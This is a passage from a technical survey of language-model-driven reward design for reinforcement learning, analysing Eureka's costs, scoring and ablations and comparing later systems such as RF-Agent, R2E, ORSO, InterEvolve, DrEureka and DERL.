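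Eureka uses up to 80 training runs per search and 400 per task, so the 29 tasks in the paper could take as many as 11,600 runs, not counting the final tests. AutoRL needed 12 hours per run for its navigation agents, and at that speed 400 runs would take 200 days one after another. Ma and colleagues completed each search in less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. They could do this because their simulator, Isaac Gym, runs both the physics and the training on the graphics processor, which makes learning up to a thousand times faster than in conventional simulators.

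The prompts also use a lot of text. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured about 663,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one Eureka search on other robot tasks, compared with 2,300 for a single use of Language to Rewards.

### One program and three revisions

In one task, a simulated hand must turn an object to a target orientation. This is a simplified version of a reward program for the task, after several revisions:

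```python
def reward(misalignment, finger_gap, spin):
    rotation = exp(-30 * misalignment)     # constant was 20
    closeness = exp(-10 * finger_gap)      # was finger_gap itself
    if spin > 0.5:                         # new term
        penalty = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5))
    else:
        penalty = 0.0
    total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
    return total, {"rotation": rotation,
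                   "closeness": closeness,
                   "penalty": penalty}
```

The first revision changes a constant. Misalignment ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, and at a misalignment of 0.1 the change lowers the rotation component from 0.14 to 0.05. The agent therefore has to match the target more closely to earn much reward.

The second revision changes a formula. The original program added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the agent earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object. The revised program instead uses an exponential that is highest when a finger touches the object. Searching over a template's constants could have corrected the error only if the template allowed a negative weight.

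The third revision adds a penalty on the object's spin speed, but above the threshold of 0.5 the penalty shrinks as the speed rises. It is close to 1 just above the threshold and less than 0.01 at a speed of 1.5, so it discourages slow turning and has almost no effect on fast turning.

The same mistake appears in another program for this task, where a term that GPT-4 described as penalising large angular velocities actually penalises slow turning. The hand's score still rose from 9.29 targets in a row to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the term. Each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be luck, but a penalty for slow turning may also help. The search selects programs by their scores, whether or not GPT-4's explanations are correct, so anyone checking a reward has to work through the formulas and not rely on the comments.

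### Reward reflection

A fitness score alone shows that a reward is poor, but not which component is at fault. The reward reflection therefore lists the value of every component at ten points during training, along with the fitness and episode length. Each program has to return its components separately so that they can be tracked.

After the numbers, the prompt gives GPT-4 general advice on revising the reward. If the agent almost never succeeds, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should bring it into a similar range.

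In a search on the running humanoid, GPT-4 had written one component as $e^{v}$, where $v$ is forward speed, and another as $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the height of the torso. The summary included these values:

| Measurement | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 204.21 |
| Height component | 3.26 | 3.27 |
| Fitness | −0.05 | 3.67 |

GPT-4 wrote that the height component had little effect. It changed the two components to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$ and added a penalty for effort. The best fitness during training rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

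The revision left the two components better balanced. Dividing $h$ by 10 made the height component even flatter, but the change to the speed component was much larger. At the speed the agent had reached, an extra metre per second had added about 60 times as much reward as an extra metre of height, and after the revision it added about five times as much.

### Why broken programs do little harm

GPT-4 sometimes writes a program that doesn't run, for example because it uses a variable that doesn't exist. The 16 programs in a batch are independent samples, so if each fails with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is $p^{16}$. Even if 80% of programs fail, this is

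$$0.8^{16} \approx 0.028,$$

or about 3%. In all the environments that Ma and colleagues tested, the first batch contained at least one working program.

Sun and colleagues measured failure rates with a later version of GPT-4 on 12 other robot tasks. On average, 17% of Eureka's programs failed to run. The rate was 48% for Text2Reward, which asks for a complete program in one attempt, and 6% for Language to Rewards, in which the model only sets numbers for functions people have already written. At a failure rate of 17%, a whole batch of 16 programs would almost never fail. But the rate can be much higher on a difficult task, and if it were 95%, all 16 would fail 44% of the time.

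Batches also help with programs that run but train the agent badly. Suppose one program in ten is a good reward. A batch of 16 then has an 81% chance of containing at least one. Eureka has to run training with every program to find out which are good, and this accounts for most of its computation.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot. Nine tasks, including balancing a pole, running and opening a cabinet, come with Isaac Gym. The other 20 use a pair of five-fingered robot hands, called Shadow Hands, for jobs such as throwing an object from one hand to the other or twisting off a bottle cap. They compared Eureka's rewards with the original ones, written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

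Each final reward's score was the average of the highest fitness that each of its five new agents reached among ten points during training.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. The paper's headline result is that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently counts ties as wins, since it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the human rewards.

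Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a humanoid in a different simulator, MuJoCo, with almost no change to the prompts. The agent reached a forward speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one, so the method isn't tied to Isaac Gym.

Ma and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-4 did well by remembering published rewards, because both sets of tasks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. This argument is stronger for the two-handed tasks than for the running humanoid, since an older version of the humanoid task was already public in 2016. Most of Eureka's rewards also correlate only weakly with the human-written ones, which is further evidence against copying.

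### The human-normalized score

Fitness has different units in different tasks, so Ma and colleagues convert it to a human-normalized score before averaging:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\lvert F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}} \rvert}.$$

Here $F_{\text{method}}$ is the fitness of agents trained on the reward being scored, $F_{\text{human}}$ is the fitness of agents trained on the human reward, and $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the fitness of agents trained directly on the fitness function. A score of 0 means training on the reward works no better than training on the fitness function. A score of 1 means the reward is as good as the human reward, provided the human reward beats training on the fitness function.

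The score becomes unreliable when the human reward is only slightly better than training on fitness, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Results from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, show how much this can matter. They reran Eureka on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks with a newer model, GPT-4o. The last column here follows from their results:

| Task | Trained on fitness | Human reward | Eureka | Normalized score |
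|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", running | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
| Humanoid, running | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Four-legged robot, following set speeds | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter, hovering | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Shadow Hand, turning an object | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |
| Allegro hand, turning an object | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| Robot arm, opening a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |

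The average of 2.00, twice the score of the human rewards, depends heavily on the cabinet task, which contributes about half of the total. Without that task, the average is 1.19. The median of all seven tasks is 1.04. Eureka did worse than the human reward on both running tasks.

The cabinet score is also very uncertain. The human reward's success rate of 0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.07 between training runs. If the rate had been one standard deviation higher, at 0.18, Eureka's normalized score would have been 3.4 rather than 6.9, with no change in Eureka's own performance.

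To limit such outliers, Ma and colleagues cap each task's score at 3 before calculating the 52% average. They also raise negative scores to 0, so a reward that does much worse than training on fitness counts the same as one that equals it. With both limits, the average in the table would be 1.45. The average gain across the same seven results is therefore 100%, 45% or 19%, depending on how one treats the cabinet task.

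A normalised gain of 52% also does not mean a 52% higher success rate. On the two-handed tasks, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists average success rates of 45.9% for the human rewards and 55.3% for Eureka, a relative gain of about 20%. Raw success rates are easier to interpret and need no conversion for these tasks.

### Which parts of the method matter

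To test whether revising programs helps, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 programs with one round of 32 first attempts. The two rounds gave better rewards on both sets of tasks, so the first batch evidently helped GPT-4 write better programs in the second. Five rounds of 16 did better still, but they did not compare these with 80 first attempts, so the benefit of the later rounds over plain sampling is less certain.

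In a second test, GPT-4 received only the fitness values, without the values of the reward's components. The average normalized score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for robots with many joints. Rewards for these robots usually need several components, so seeing each component's values presumably helps GPT-4 more in deciding what to change. Ma and colleagues averaged the five searches here instead of taking the best one, which better indicates the loss in a typical search.

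The choice of language model also matters. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. Gao and colleagues found a larger drop when they replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The average normalized score fell from 2.00 to 0.63, and Eureka beat the human reward on only three of seven tasks. They limited the search to 80 programs per task, while Ma and colleagues could choose the best of five such searches. Extra searches may partly make up for a weaker model.

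With GPT-4o-mini, extra samples weren't always enough for Eureka on two-handed tasks. Gao and colleagues raised the limit to 512 programs, but on some tasks where human-written rewards worked well, such as stacking blocks and removing a bottle cap, Eureka's success rate was less than half that of the human-written rewards. Eureka did well on tasks where the human-written reward was poor.

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with their own version of Language to Rewards. Language to Rewards was about as good on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but far behind on those with many joints. It did worse even than Eureka's first round, when both methods had generated the same number of programs. For pouring from a kettle, one of its rewards was for keeping the hands close to the handles and the spout close to the bucket's handle, and the agent succeeded 7% of the time.

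Ma and colleagues gave this version an advantage by building its terms from the human rewards where they could. But they gave every term the same weight, whereas in the original system GPT-4 sets the weights. They also trained its agents with reinforcement learning, while the original used a planner. The results suggest that writing free-form code works better than combining fixed terms, but they probably overstate the difference between the two systems.

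### Was the comparison with human rewards fair?

Eureka was at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, came from the original tasks, whose designers had tuned them to work well with the human rewards. Eureka's rewards might have scored higher with settings tuned for them. Ma and colleagues suspect that this mismatch also made the learning curves for Eureka's rewards less smooth on the two-handed tasks.

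Other choices favoured Eureka. Its search could test up to 400 rewards per task against the same fitness function used to compare them with the human rewards. The people who wrote the human rewards also seem to have worked by trial and error, since one of them left discarded formulas in the code as comments. But nobody recorded how many versions they tried, and they may have stopped as soon as the agent learned the task.

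Scoring each agent at its best point in training may also have helped Eureka slightly, because its agents' performance varied more during training. If two agents perform equally well on average, the one whose performance varies more will usually have the higher peak.

Retraining on each final reward corrects for a lucky run during the search, but it doesn't show how much the results vary from one search to another. Each task has only one final reward, the best from five searches, so someone who runs only one search should expect a somewhat worse reward. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards performed worse than the human ones on the ant and the humanoid, even with a newer model.

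Eureka also lacks a comparison with a numerical search that starts from the human reward. AutoRL and its successor had already found large gains from tuning only the weights of a human-written formula. If 400 training runs spent tuning the weights of the Isaac Gym rewards closed most of the gap, much of Eureka's advantage would come from the search and not from GPT-4's ability to write code. The 32-sample test doesn't settle this, because GPT-4 wrote the programs in both conditions. Another useful test would give an expert the same 400 runs and training summaries. The existing results support using Eureka where a fitness function exists and simulation takes little compute, but without these tests they don't establish that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert with equal resources.

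### Spinning a pen

The paper's most striking demonstration is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Training had two stages:

1. *Turning the pen.* Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to a target orientation, and an agent trained on random targets.
2. *Spinning it.* The same agent continued to train on the same reward, but the targets now followed a fixed sequence that made up one full spin. Each time the pen reached a target, the next one appeared, and the sequence repeated for as long as the hand kept up.

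After the second stage, the hand spun the pen many times in a row. An agent trained only on the first stage didn't complete a single spin, and neither did one trained on the spinning sequence from the start. An untrained agent probably rarely reaches the first few targets in a fixed sequence, while it learns to handle the pen in every position from random targets. Ma and colleagues used the same method to train spins around several other axes.

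The reward alone was therefore not enough. People divided the task into two stages and chose the sequence of targets, while Eureka's search produced only the reward. Isaac Gym already had a human-written reward for turning an object in the hand, but the experiment didn't include an agent trained on it through the same two stages. Such an agent might also have learned to spin the pen.

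## Reducing the cost and improving the search after Eureka

Later systems keep Eureka's loop of writing reward programs, training policies with them and revising them, but change parts of it to save training runs or make better use of them. In most of their papers, Eureka is limited to 80 training runs or fewer, so the reported improvements are usually over a single Eureka search rather than the best of five.

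### Searching from more than one program

Eureka always revises the latest round's best program, even after a bad round. RF-Agent, the system of Gao and colleagues, can go back. It keeps every program in a tree, in which the branches below a program are revisions of it. To pick the next program to revise, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search starts at the top of the tree and moves at each level to the program with the highest

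$$U = \bar{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right).$$

$\bar{Q}$ reflects the fitness of the program and its best descendants, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N$ counts the search's visits to the program, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts its visits to the program's parent. The term $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy, which helps when every program so far has scored close to zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on.

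Suppose program A has a $\bar{Q}$ of 0.8 after eight visits and program B has 0.5 after two. Ignoring $v$, A scores 1.19 and B scores 1.27 when $\lambda = 0.5$, so the search tries B, the less explored program. Later, when $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.2, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.81, so the search picks A.

RF-Agent then prompts the language model for several kinds of revision. The model may change the program's structure or only its constants, borrow parts from other high-scoring programs, reason from the sequence of revisions that led to the current program, or write a program unlike the others in the tree.

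On seven Isaac Gym tasks, with GPT-4o and 80 programs per method, RF-Agent's average human-normalized score was 2.68 and Eureka's was 2.00. Most of that lead comes from the cabinet task, and without it the averages are 1.34 and 1.19. RF-Agent's relative lead is larger with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 1.25 to 0.83, so a better search seems to partly compensate for a weaker model.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler memory, a pool of the five best programs so far, and gives the language model three instructions. As "Explorer" it writes a reward unlike two from the pool, as "Guardian" it makes small stabilising changes to the best one, and as "Evolver" it combines two. After a free first round, 12 of the 16 programs come from the Explorer, but by the fifth round none do.

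Their experiment is the best available comparison of these searches, because every method had 80 programs and the same language model, Qwen3-Max:

| Source of the reward | Ant | Allegro hand | Shadow Hand | Cabinet | Average, six tasks | Average without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.33 | 11.37 | 6.94 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 6.59 | 19.24 | 4.93 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
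| REvolve, automatic feedback | 4.43 | 21.96 | 8.16 | 0.72 | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 6.72 | 20.42 | 7.97 | 0.82 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 7.26 | 23.45 | 8.96 | 1.00 | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The averages are normalized scores and also cover a quadruped and a quadcopter. The paper reports an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but its task scores give 1.97. REvolve ran without the human votes it was designed for. Some of the gaps are also smaller than the variation between training runs. On the Shadow Hand, scores for RF-Agent's reward had a standard deviation of 3.6 between runs, so R2E's lead of 1.0 could be due to chance.

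Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of programs per round. Five rounds of eight programs beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks they tried, with 40 training runs instead of 48. With those 40 runs, R2E matched Eureka's 80-run result on the ant and beat it on the Allegro hand. Smaller batches over more rounds therefore make better use of training runs, although the rounds have to run one after another.

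### Good structure, bad constants

A reward program can have the right terms and still fail because one weight is ten times too large. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) corrects such constants during training, using execution feedback and discrepancies in rankings. According to *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another system, R* (2025), swaps branches between the syntax trees of reward programs, much as genetic programming does, and separately tunes the constants from preferences.

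Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, leave the constants to CMA-ES, a numerical optimiser. Their robot is a humanoid, the Unitree G1, with tasks such as kicking a box to a mark or tipping it onto another face. A reward program divides the task into stages, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on. One round of the search goes like this:

1. *Propose.* A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads how the best program so far succeeded and failed, and writes several new ones.
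2. *Tune.* For each new program, CMA-ES draws sets of constants from a bell-shaped distribution, tries them in simulation, and shifts the distribution towards those that worked best.
3. *Confirm.* The strongest new program and the current best each run three more times. The new one takes over only if its lead is larger than the noise between runs.

No agent learns during this search. Xu and colleagues trained a single controller beforehand, on human motions with objects adapted to the robot's body, and a vector $z$ tells it which behaviour to produce. They compute $z$ from the reward $r$ by

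$$z = \text{proj}\Big(\sum_n \alpha_n B(s_n)\Big), \qquad \alpha_n \propto r(s_n)\,e^{\beta r(s_n)}.$$

The $s_n$ are stored states of the robot and object, $B(s_n)$ is a learned description of each one, $\beta$ sets how strongly high rewards dominate, and proj puts the result in the form the controller expects. States with high rewards get the most weight, so the controller steers toward similar states. Testing a reward therefore takes a batch of short simulations instead of a training run, and a full search took 2.1 GPU-hours.

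Across eight families of tasks, human-written programs succeeded 8% of the time, or 18% after tuning. The language model's first attempts succeeded 32% of the time, or 35% after tuning, and the full search reached 86.5%. Without CMA-ES tuning, the search reached 52%. Tuning therefore added 3 percentage points to the first attempts and about 35 to the search, probably because the search otherwise rejects good structures whose initial constants are poor.

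The comparison with tuned first attempts is unequal because those used 0.6 GPU-hours. The experiment also has no Eureka baseline. The controller limits what any reward can achieve, and kicking remained the hardest task because the training data contain few kicks.

### Spending less training on poor rewards

Eureka trains an agent on a bad reward for as long as on a good one. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead divides training into slices, each a hundredth of a normal run. Each candidate reward has its own agent, whose training is paused between slices. After each slice, the system measures the agent's fitness and chooses which agent to train next.

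This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. D³RB performed best among the selection rules that Zhang and colleagues tried. It trains a weaker candidate only until its total shortfall matches that of the best one. Suppose the highest possible fitness is 10, agent A scores 5 after every slice and agent B scores 9. A falls short by 5 each time and B by 1, so their totals stay equal if B gets five slices for each of A's. Out of 60 slices, A gets 10 and B gets 50. In practice, the rule has to estimate the shortfalls, which change as the agents learn.

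Zhang and colleagues tested this on six Isaac Gym tasks with GPT-4, using budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's fitness was 56% higher than that of a search that trained every candidate in full. They estimate that ORSO on one graphics processor matched the human-designed rewards about as fast as the full-training search did on up to eight. They present the full-training search as Eureka's approach, but Eureka normally uses 80 runs per search, so the 56% applies only to very small budgets.

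Selecting rewards after partial training favours those that work quickly, as population-based training also does. ORSO's guarantee assumes that one candidate has the highest cumulative fitness at every point in training. A reward that helps only after long training, like the one for catching fish in Sorg's grid world, breaks that assumption and may never get enough training time.

MLREF tries to save effort by reusing parts of earlier rewards. It stores named components, such as a term for keeping hold of a handle, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. Each weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the component's value correlated with the agent's fitness during training. That correlation can be misleading, because a component's value may rise only because the agent is getting better at the task. If a whole round of changes fails, the system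 returns to the previous set of components.

This does not reduce the number of training runs. MLREF used 81 per task, while Eureka and RF-Agent each used 80. Liu and colleagues report that MLREF leads the better of the other two methods by 25% on the seven Isaac Gym tasks, but all of that lead comes from the cabinet task. Without it, Eureka has the highest average, 1.64, followed by MLREF with 1.56 and RF-Agent with 1.49. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average success rate, 71% compared with Eureka's 66%, but it had the best result on only two of them.

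Eureka does much better here than in the other papers, perhaps partly because of the language model, since all three methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o in MLREF, performance on three test tasks fell to 41% of the full system's. Removing the store of components instead reduced it to 73%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the search method, and scores from papers that used different models are weak evidence of which search is better. Eureka's raw scores for the ant also differ, at 12.35 in this paper, 5.77 in Gao and colleagues' and 6.59 in Chang and colleagues'.

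### Finding out why a reward failed

Eureka's summaries contain only numbers, and very different failures can produce the same numbers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) splits an instruction into steps and has GPT-5 watch recordings of the trained agent, score each step from 0 to 1, and describe what went wrong.

In one search, a humanoid was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned its torso against it. The package reached the goal, so the success rate was perfect. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact step 0.5 and described the leaning. It then rewrote the reward for forward movement as

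$$r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}}),$$

where the $c$ values measure each hand's contact with the box. Moving the box now earned this reward only when both hands touched it.

Both systems used the same model and number of training runs, 20 or 40 per task. On 12 tabletop tasks, the success rate was 90% for the new system and 87% for Eureka. On four humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often, but the new system followed the instructions better, scoring 0.70 out of 1 to Eureka's 0.47. GPT-4.1 gave those scores by watching recordings, which is close to how the new system picks its rewards. Some of the advantage may therefore come from selecting rewards by a different fitness measure rather than from better diagnosis. Adding video analysis to Eureka raised the score from 0.35 to 0.82 on two of the tasks, but that test doesn't separate the effect of selection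 from that of diagnosis.

A reward can also be checked without training or watching anyone. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, do this for two cooks in the game Overcooked. They put the simulator in a recorded state and compute how much more reward a cook gets for acting than for standing still,

$$d = r(\text{act}) - r(\text{stay}).$$

If $d$ is positive for a useless action, the reward is faulty. The game's built-in shaping reward gave +5 for picking up a soup that nobody had ordered. In 150 test episodes, agents trained on this reward delivered 407 soups, all worthless.

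Penalising useless actions fixed the incentive, but the agents then delivered nothing. They began to cooperate only when the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also gave a share of the reward for using ingredients to the cook who passes them across the counter. Urgun and Gungor confirmed that sharing mattered by giving all of that reward to the cook at the pot. This left the team's total reward for any given play unchanged, but the game score collapsed to 0.4.

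With new agents, the repaired reward scored 87, compared with 65 for an adapted version of Eureka and 37 for the same language-model agent without the measurements. Each method ran only one search per task, and each search was limited to six training runs, so luck could explain part of the difference. Doubling the training time narrowed the lead over Eureka to 168 against 163, which suggests the repaired reward mainly made learning faster.

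### Moving to real robots

A search that selects only on simulated performance tends to drop the reward terms that protect the hardware, as with the soccer robots' knees. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding an instruction about safe, smooth movement to Eureka's prompt. It also automates domain randomization, which varies physical properties such as friction during training so that the policy can tolerate small errors in the simulator.

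The ranges for this variation are hard to choose, because the robot fails on an unfamiliar floor if they are too narrow and learns to use far too much force if they are too wide. DrEureka first changes one property at a time and records the values at which the trained policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to vary, and by how much, within those limits. It produces 16 settings, and DrEureka trains a policy on each.

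Ma and colleagues tested all 16 on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second:

- *Plain Eureka*, with neither the safety instruction nor randomization, didn't walk at all.
- *The safety instruction alone* gave 1.21 metres per second.
- *The full method* averaged 1.66, and its best policy reached 1.83.
- *The human-designed reward and randomization* gave 1.32.

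Most of the improvement over plain Eureka therefore came from a change to the prompt. The measured limits also mattered, because without them 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that they often triggered the motors' power cut-off. The fairest comparison with the human design uses the average of 1.66, because DrEureka cannot identify its best policy before testing on the robot.

Results were less consistent for a robot hand turning a cube. DrEureka's best policy turned the cube almost three times as far as the human-designed one, but its policies held the cube for only 16 of the 20 seconds on average, while the human-designed one never dropped it. DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average, with a person holding a strap in case it fell.

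Xu and colleagues have since used InterEvolve to evolve programs in simulation for kicking and pushing a box, then run them on a physical G1 humanoid that located the box with its own camera. InterEvolve's 86.5% success rate, however, comes from simulation.

### Which method to use

When simulation takes little enough compute to make 80 training runs practical, the choice of language model is worth considering before the choice of search method. Eureka's loop with a strong current model is a reasonable baseline. The easiest improvement is to keep a few of the best programs from all rounds, as R2E does, and to run more rounds with smaller batches. Tree search is worth the added complexity mainly when the model is weak.

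When a single training run takes many hours, the designer should first test each reward on recorded states, which takes almost no computation. ORSO can then divide the remaining training budget among about eight candidates, the number that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. If learning is slow at first, it is safer to guarantee every candidate a minimum share of training. If a suitable pretrained controller exists, InterEvolve's approach avoids most of the computation, but only for behaviour that the controller is capable of.

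DrEureka has the most direct evidence for use on a real robot. Users should put limits on force and posture in both the fitness function and the prompt. They should also plan to test several policies on the hardware, with something to catch the robot, because Ma and colleagues could not tell from simulated scores which of their 16 policies would walk best.

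## Searching for rewards that train language models

The agent that learns from a reward found by search can itself be a language model. Its actions are then tokens, and it usually receives the reward only once, at the end of an answer.

Fitness is easy to measure for some of these tasks, such as mathematics problems, because a program can compare each answer with the known solution and calculate the accuracy over a set of problems. The same check can serve as the reward, which is then called an outcome reward. Essays and role-play have no such check, so another language model usually grades the answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The reward is often a sum of several terms, such as correctness, the required format, partial progress and judged quality. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) treats the weights of such terms and the other training settings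 as part of a two-level optimisation problem.

A short training run can take from 40 minutes to several hours even for a small language model with three billion parameters, so a search can try only a few dozen rewards.

### How small terms can dominate

The main systems in this section train their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often four or eight, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

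$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Now suppose all four are correct and one also earns a formatting bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1, but the advantages are the same. When the other reward terms are tied, even a tiny bonus produces advantages as large as those from correctness, which makes the weights hard to choose by hand.

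### Training the proposer

The weights of Eureka's language model never change during a search. DERL, the system in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trains the proposer too. The proposer is a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and it writes arithmetic expressions over a few human-written scoring functions. For household tasks, $g_1$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, while $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are its average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the episode. One of the expressions was

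$$g_1 + \frac{g_2\, g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}.$$

An agent that completes the task with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has $g_2 = 0.5$, $g_3 = 1$ and $g_4 = 0$, so it earns 1.25.

In each outer step, the proposer writes eight expressions, and each one is used to train a separate model on 80% of the training data. An expression's fitness is its model's success rate on the other 20%. GRPO then updates the proposer, using the eight fitness scores as rewards. Unlike a meta-gradient, this update doesn't require differentiating through the inner training.

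DERL-base starts every inner model from the same checkpoint and finds a single reward. DERL-full divides one training run into rounds, each starting from the best model of the previous round, and finds a reward for each round. In both versions, a new model then trains on the full training set with the chosen reward or sequence of rewards. These are its success rates on test data, in per cent:

| Reward | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new task types | GSM8K | MATH |
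|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Equal average of all terms | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| RLVMR (designed by hand) | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 | – | – |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 | 87.6 | 60.2 |

ALFWorld simulates a household in text, and ScienceWorld simulates school science tasks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The trained models have 1.5 billion parameters for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 3 billion for the math problems.

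In mathematics, averaging the rewards equally raised scores on GSM8K but lowered them on MATH, probably because the model got better at formatting and worse at reasoning. DERL found weights that avoided this drop, but it scored only 1.4 points higher on MATH than the outcome reward did.

The jump to 98.2% on ScienceWorld is much larger and comes from changing the reward twice during training. The gain hardly carried over to new types of task, where DERL-full did about as well as DERL-base. A control with the same breaks between rounds but an unchanged reward would show whether the new rewards caused the whole jump.

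### Did the proposer learn anything?

To test whether training the proposer helped, the DERL paper compared three searches on GSM8K, each with 56 inner runs and a smaller model. Final accuracy was 79.2% with DERL, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the expressions from a Eureka-style prompt, and 76.5% with random search, which sampled from the untrained proposer. The outcome reward alone gave 75.8%. Two more DERL searches, with four and six expressions per step, reached 79.2% and 78.9%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one lucky search. GPT-4o is an old model, however, and a current one might close the gap.

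One thing the proposer learns is to stop writing broken rewards. In one ALFWorld search, three of the first eight expressions scored zero because they either didn't run or penalised success. Over the first four steps, the average validation score rose from 44% to 87%, but the best score only rose from 89.5% to 89.8%. That 0.3-point rise is well within the variation between runs: in the fourth step, the proposer wrote one expression three times, and the three models trained on it scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%. On GSM8K, the first expressions already averaged 75.1%, so few can have failed. The average still rose to 78.3%, so the proposer must also have learned something about which working rewards are better.

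The search could also overfit by finding rewards that suit only the validation problems. Average validation and test scores rose together on ALFWorld, GSM8K and MATH, which is evidence against this, and a short formula with four terms has little capacity to overfit. But the validation problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so they can't show whether a reward works only for that collection. ALFWorld's new task types are a harder test because the search never used them. On those tasks, DERL-base succeeded more than twice as often as the equal average.

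### Fifty reward programs on one graphics processor

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, followed Eureka more closely. In each of five rounds, a language model, Kimi K2, wrote ten Python reward functions and then received a ranking of all the rewards so far. The researchers used each candidate, together with three fixed rewards for a correct answer and the required format, to train Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 500 steps. The search took about 40 hours on one GPU.

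With the fixed rewards alone, the model solved 43.8% of the test problems. Adding the best candidate raised this to 64.9%, and adding five candidates, one from each round, raised it to 66.0%. Two more training runs with the same five gave 65.2% and 62.7%, so five rewards are not clearly better than one.

Ahmadi and colleagues rank rewards by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They count a wrong answer as a false positive and a missing one as a false negative. If $a$ is accuracy, this gives

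$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a},$$

so F1 always ranks rewards in the same order as accuracy. The average F1 of the candidates rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, while the fixed rewards alone scored 0.609. The average first-round candidate was therefore slightly worse than no extra reward.

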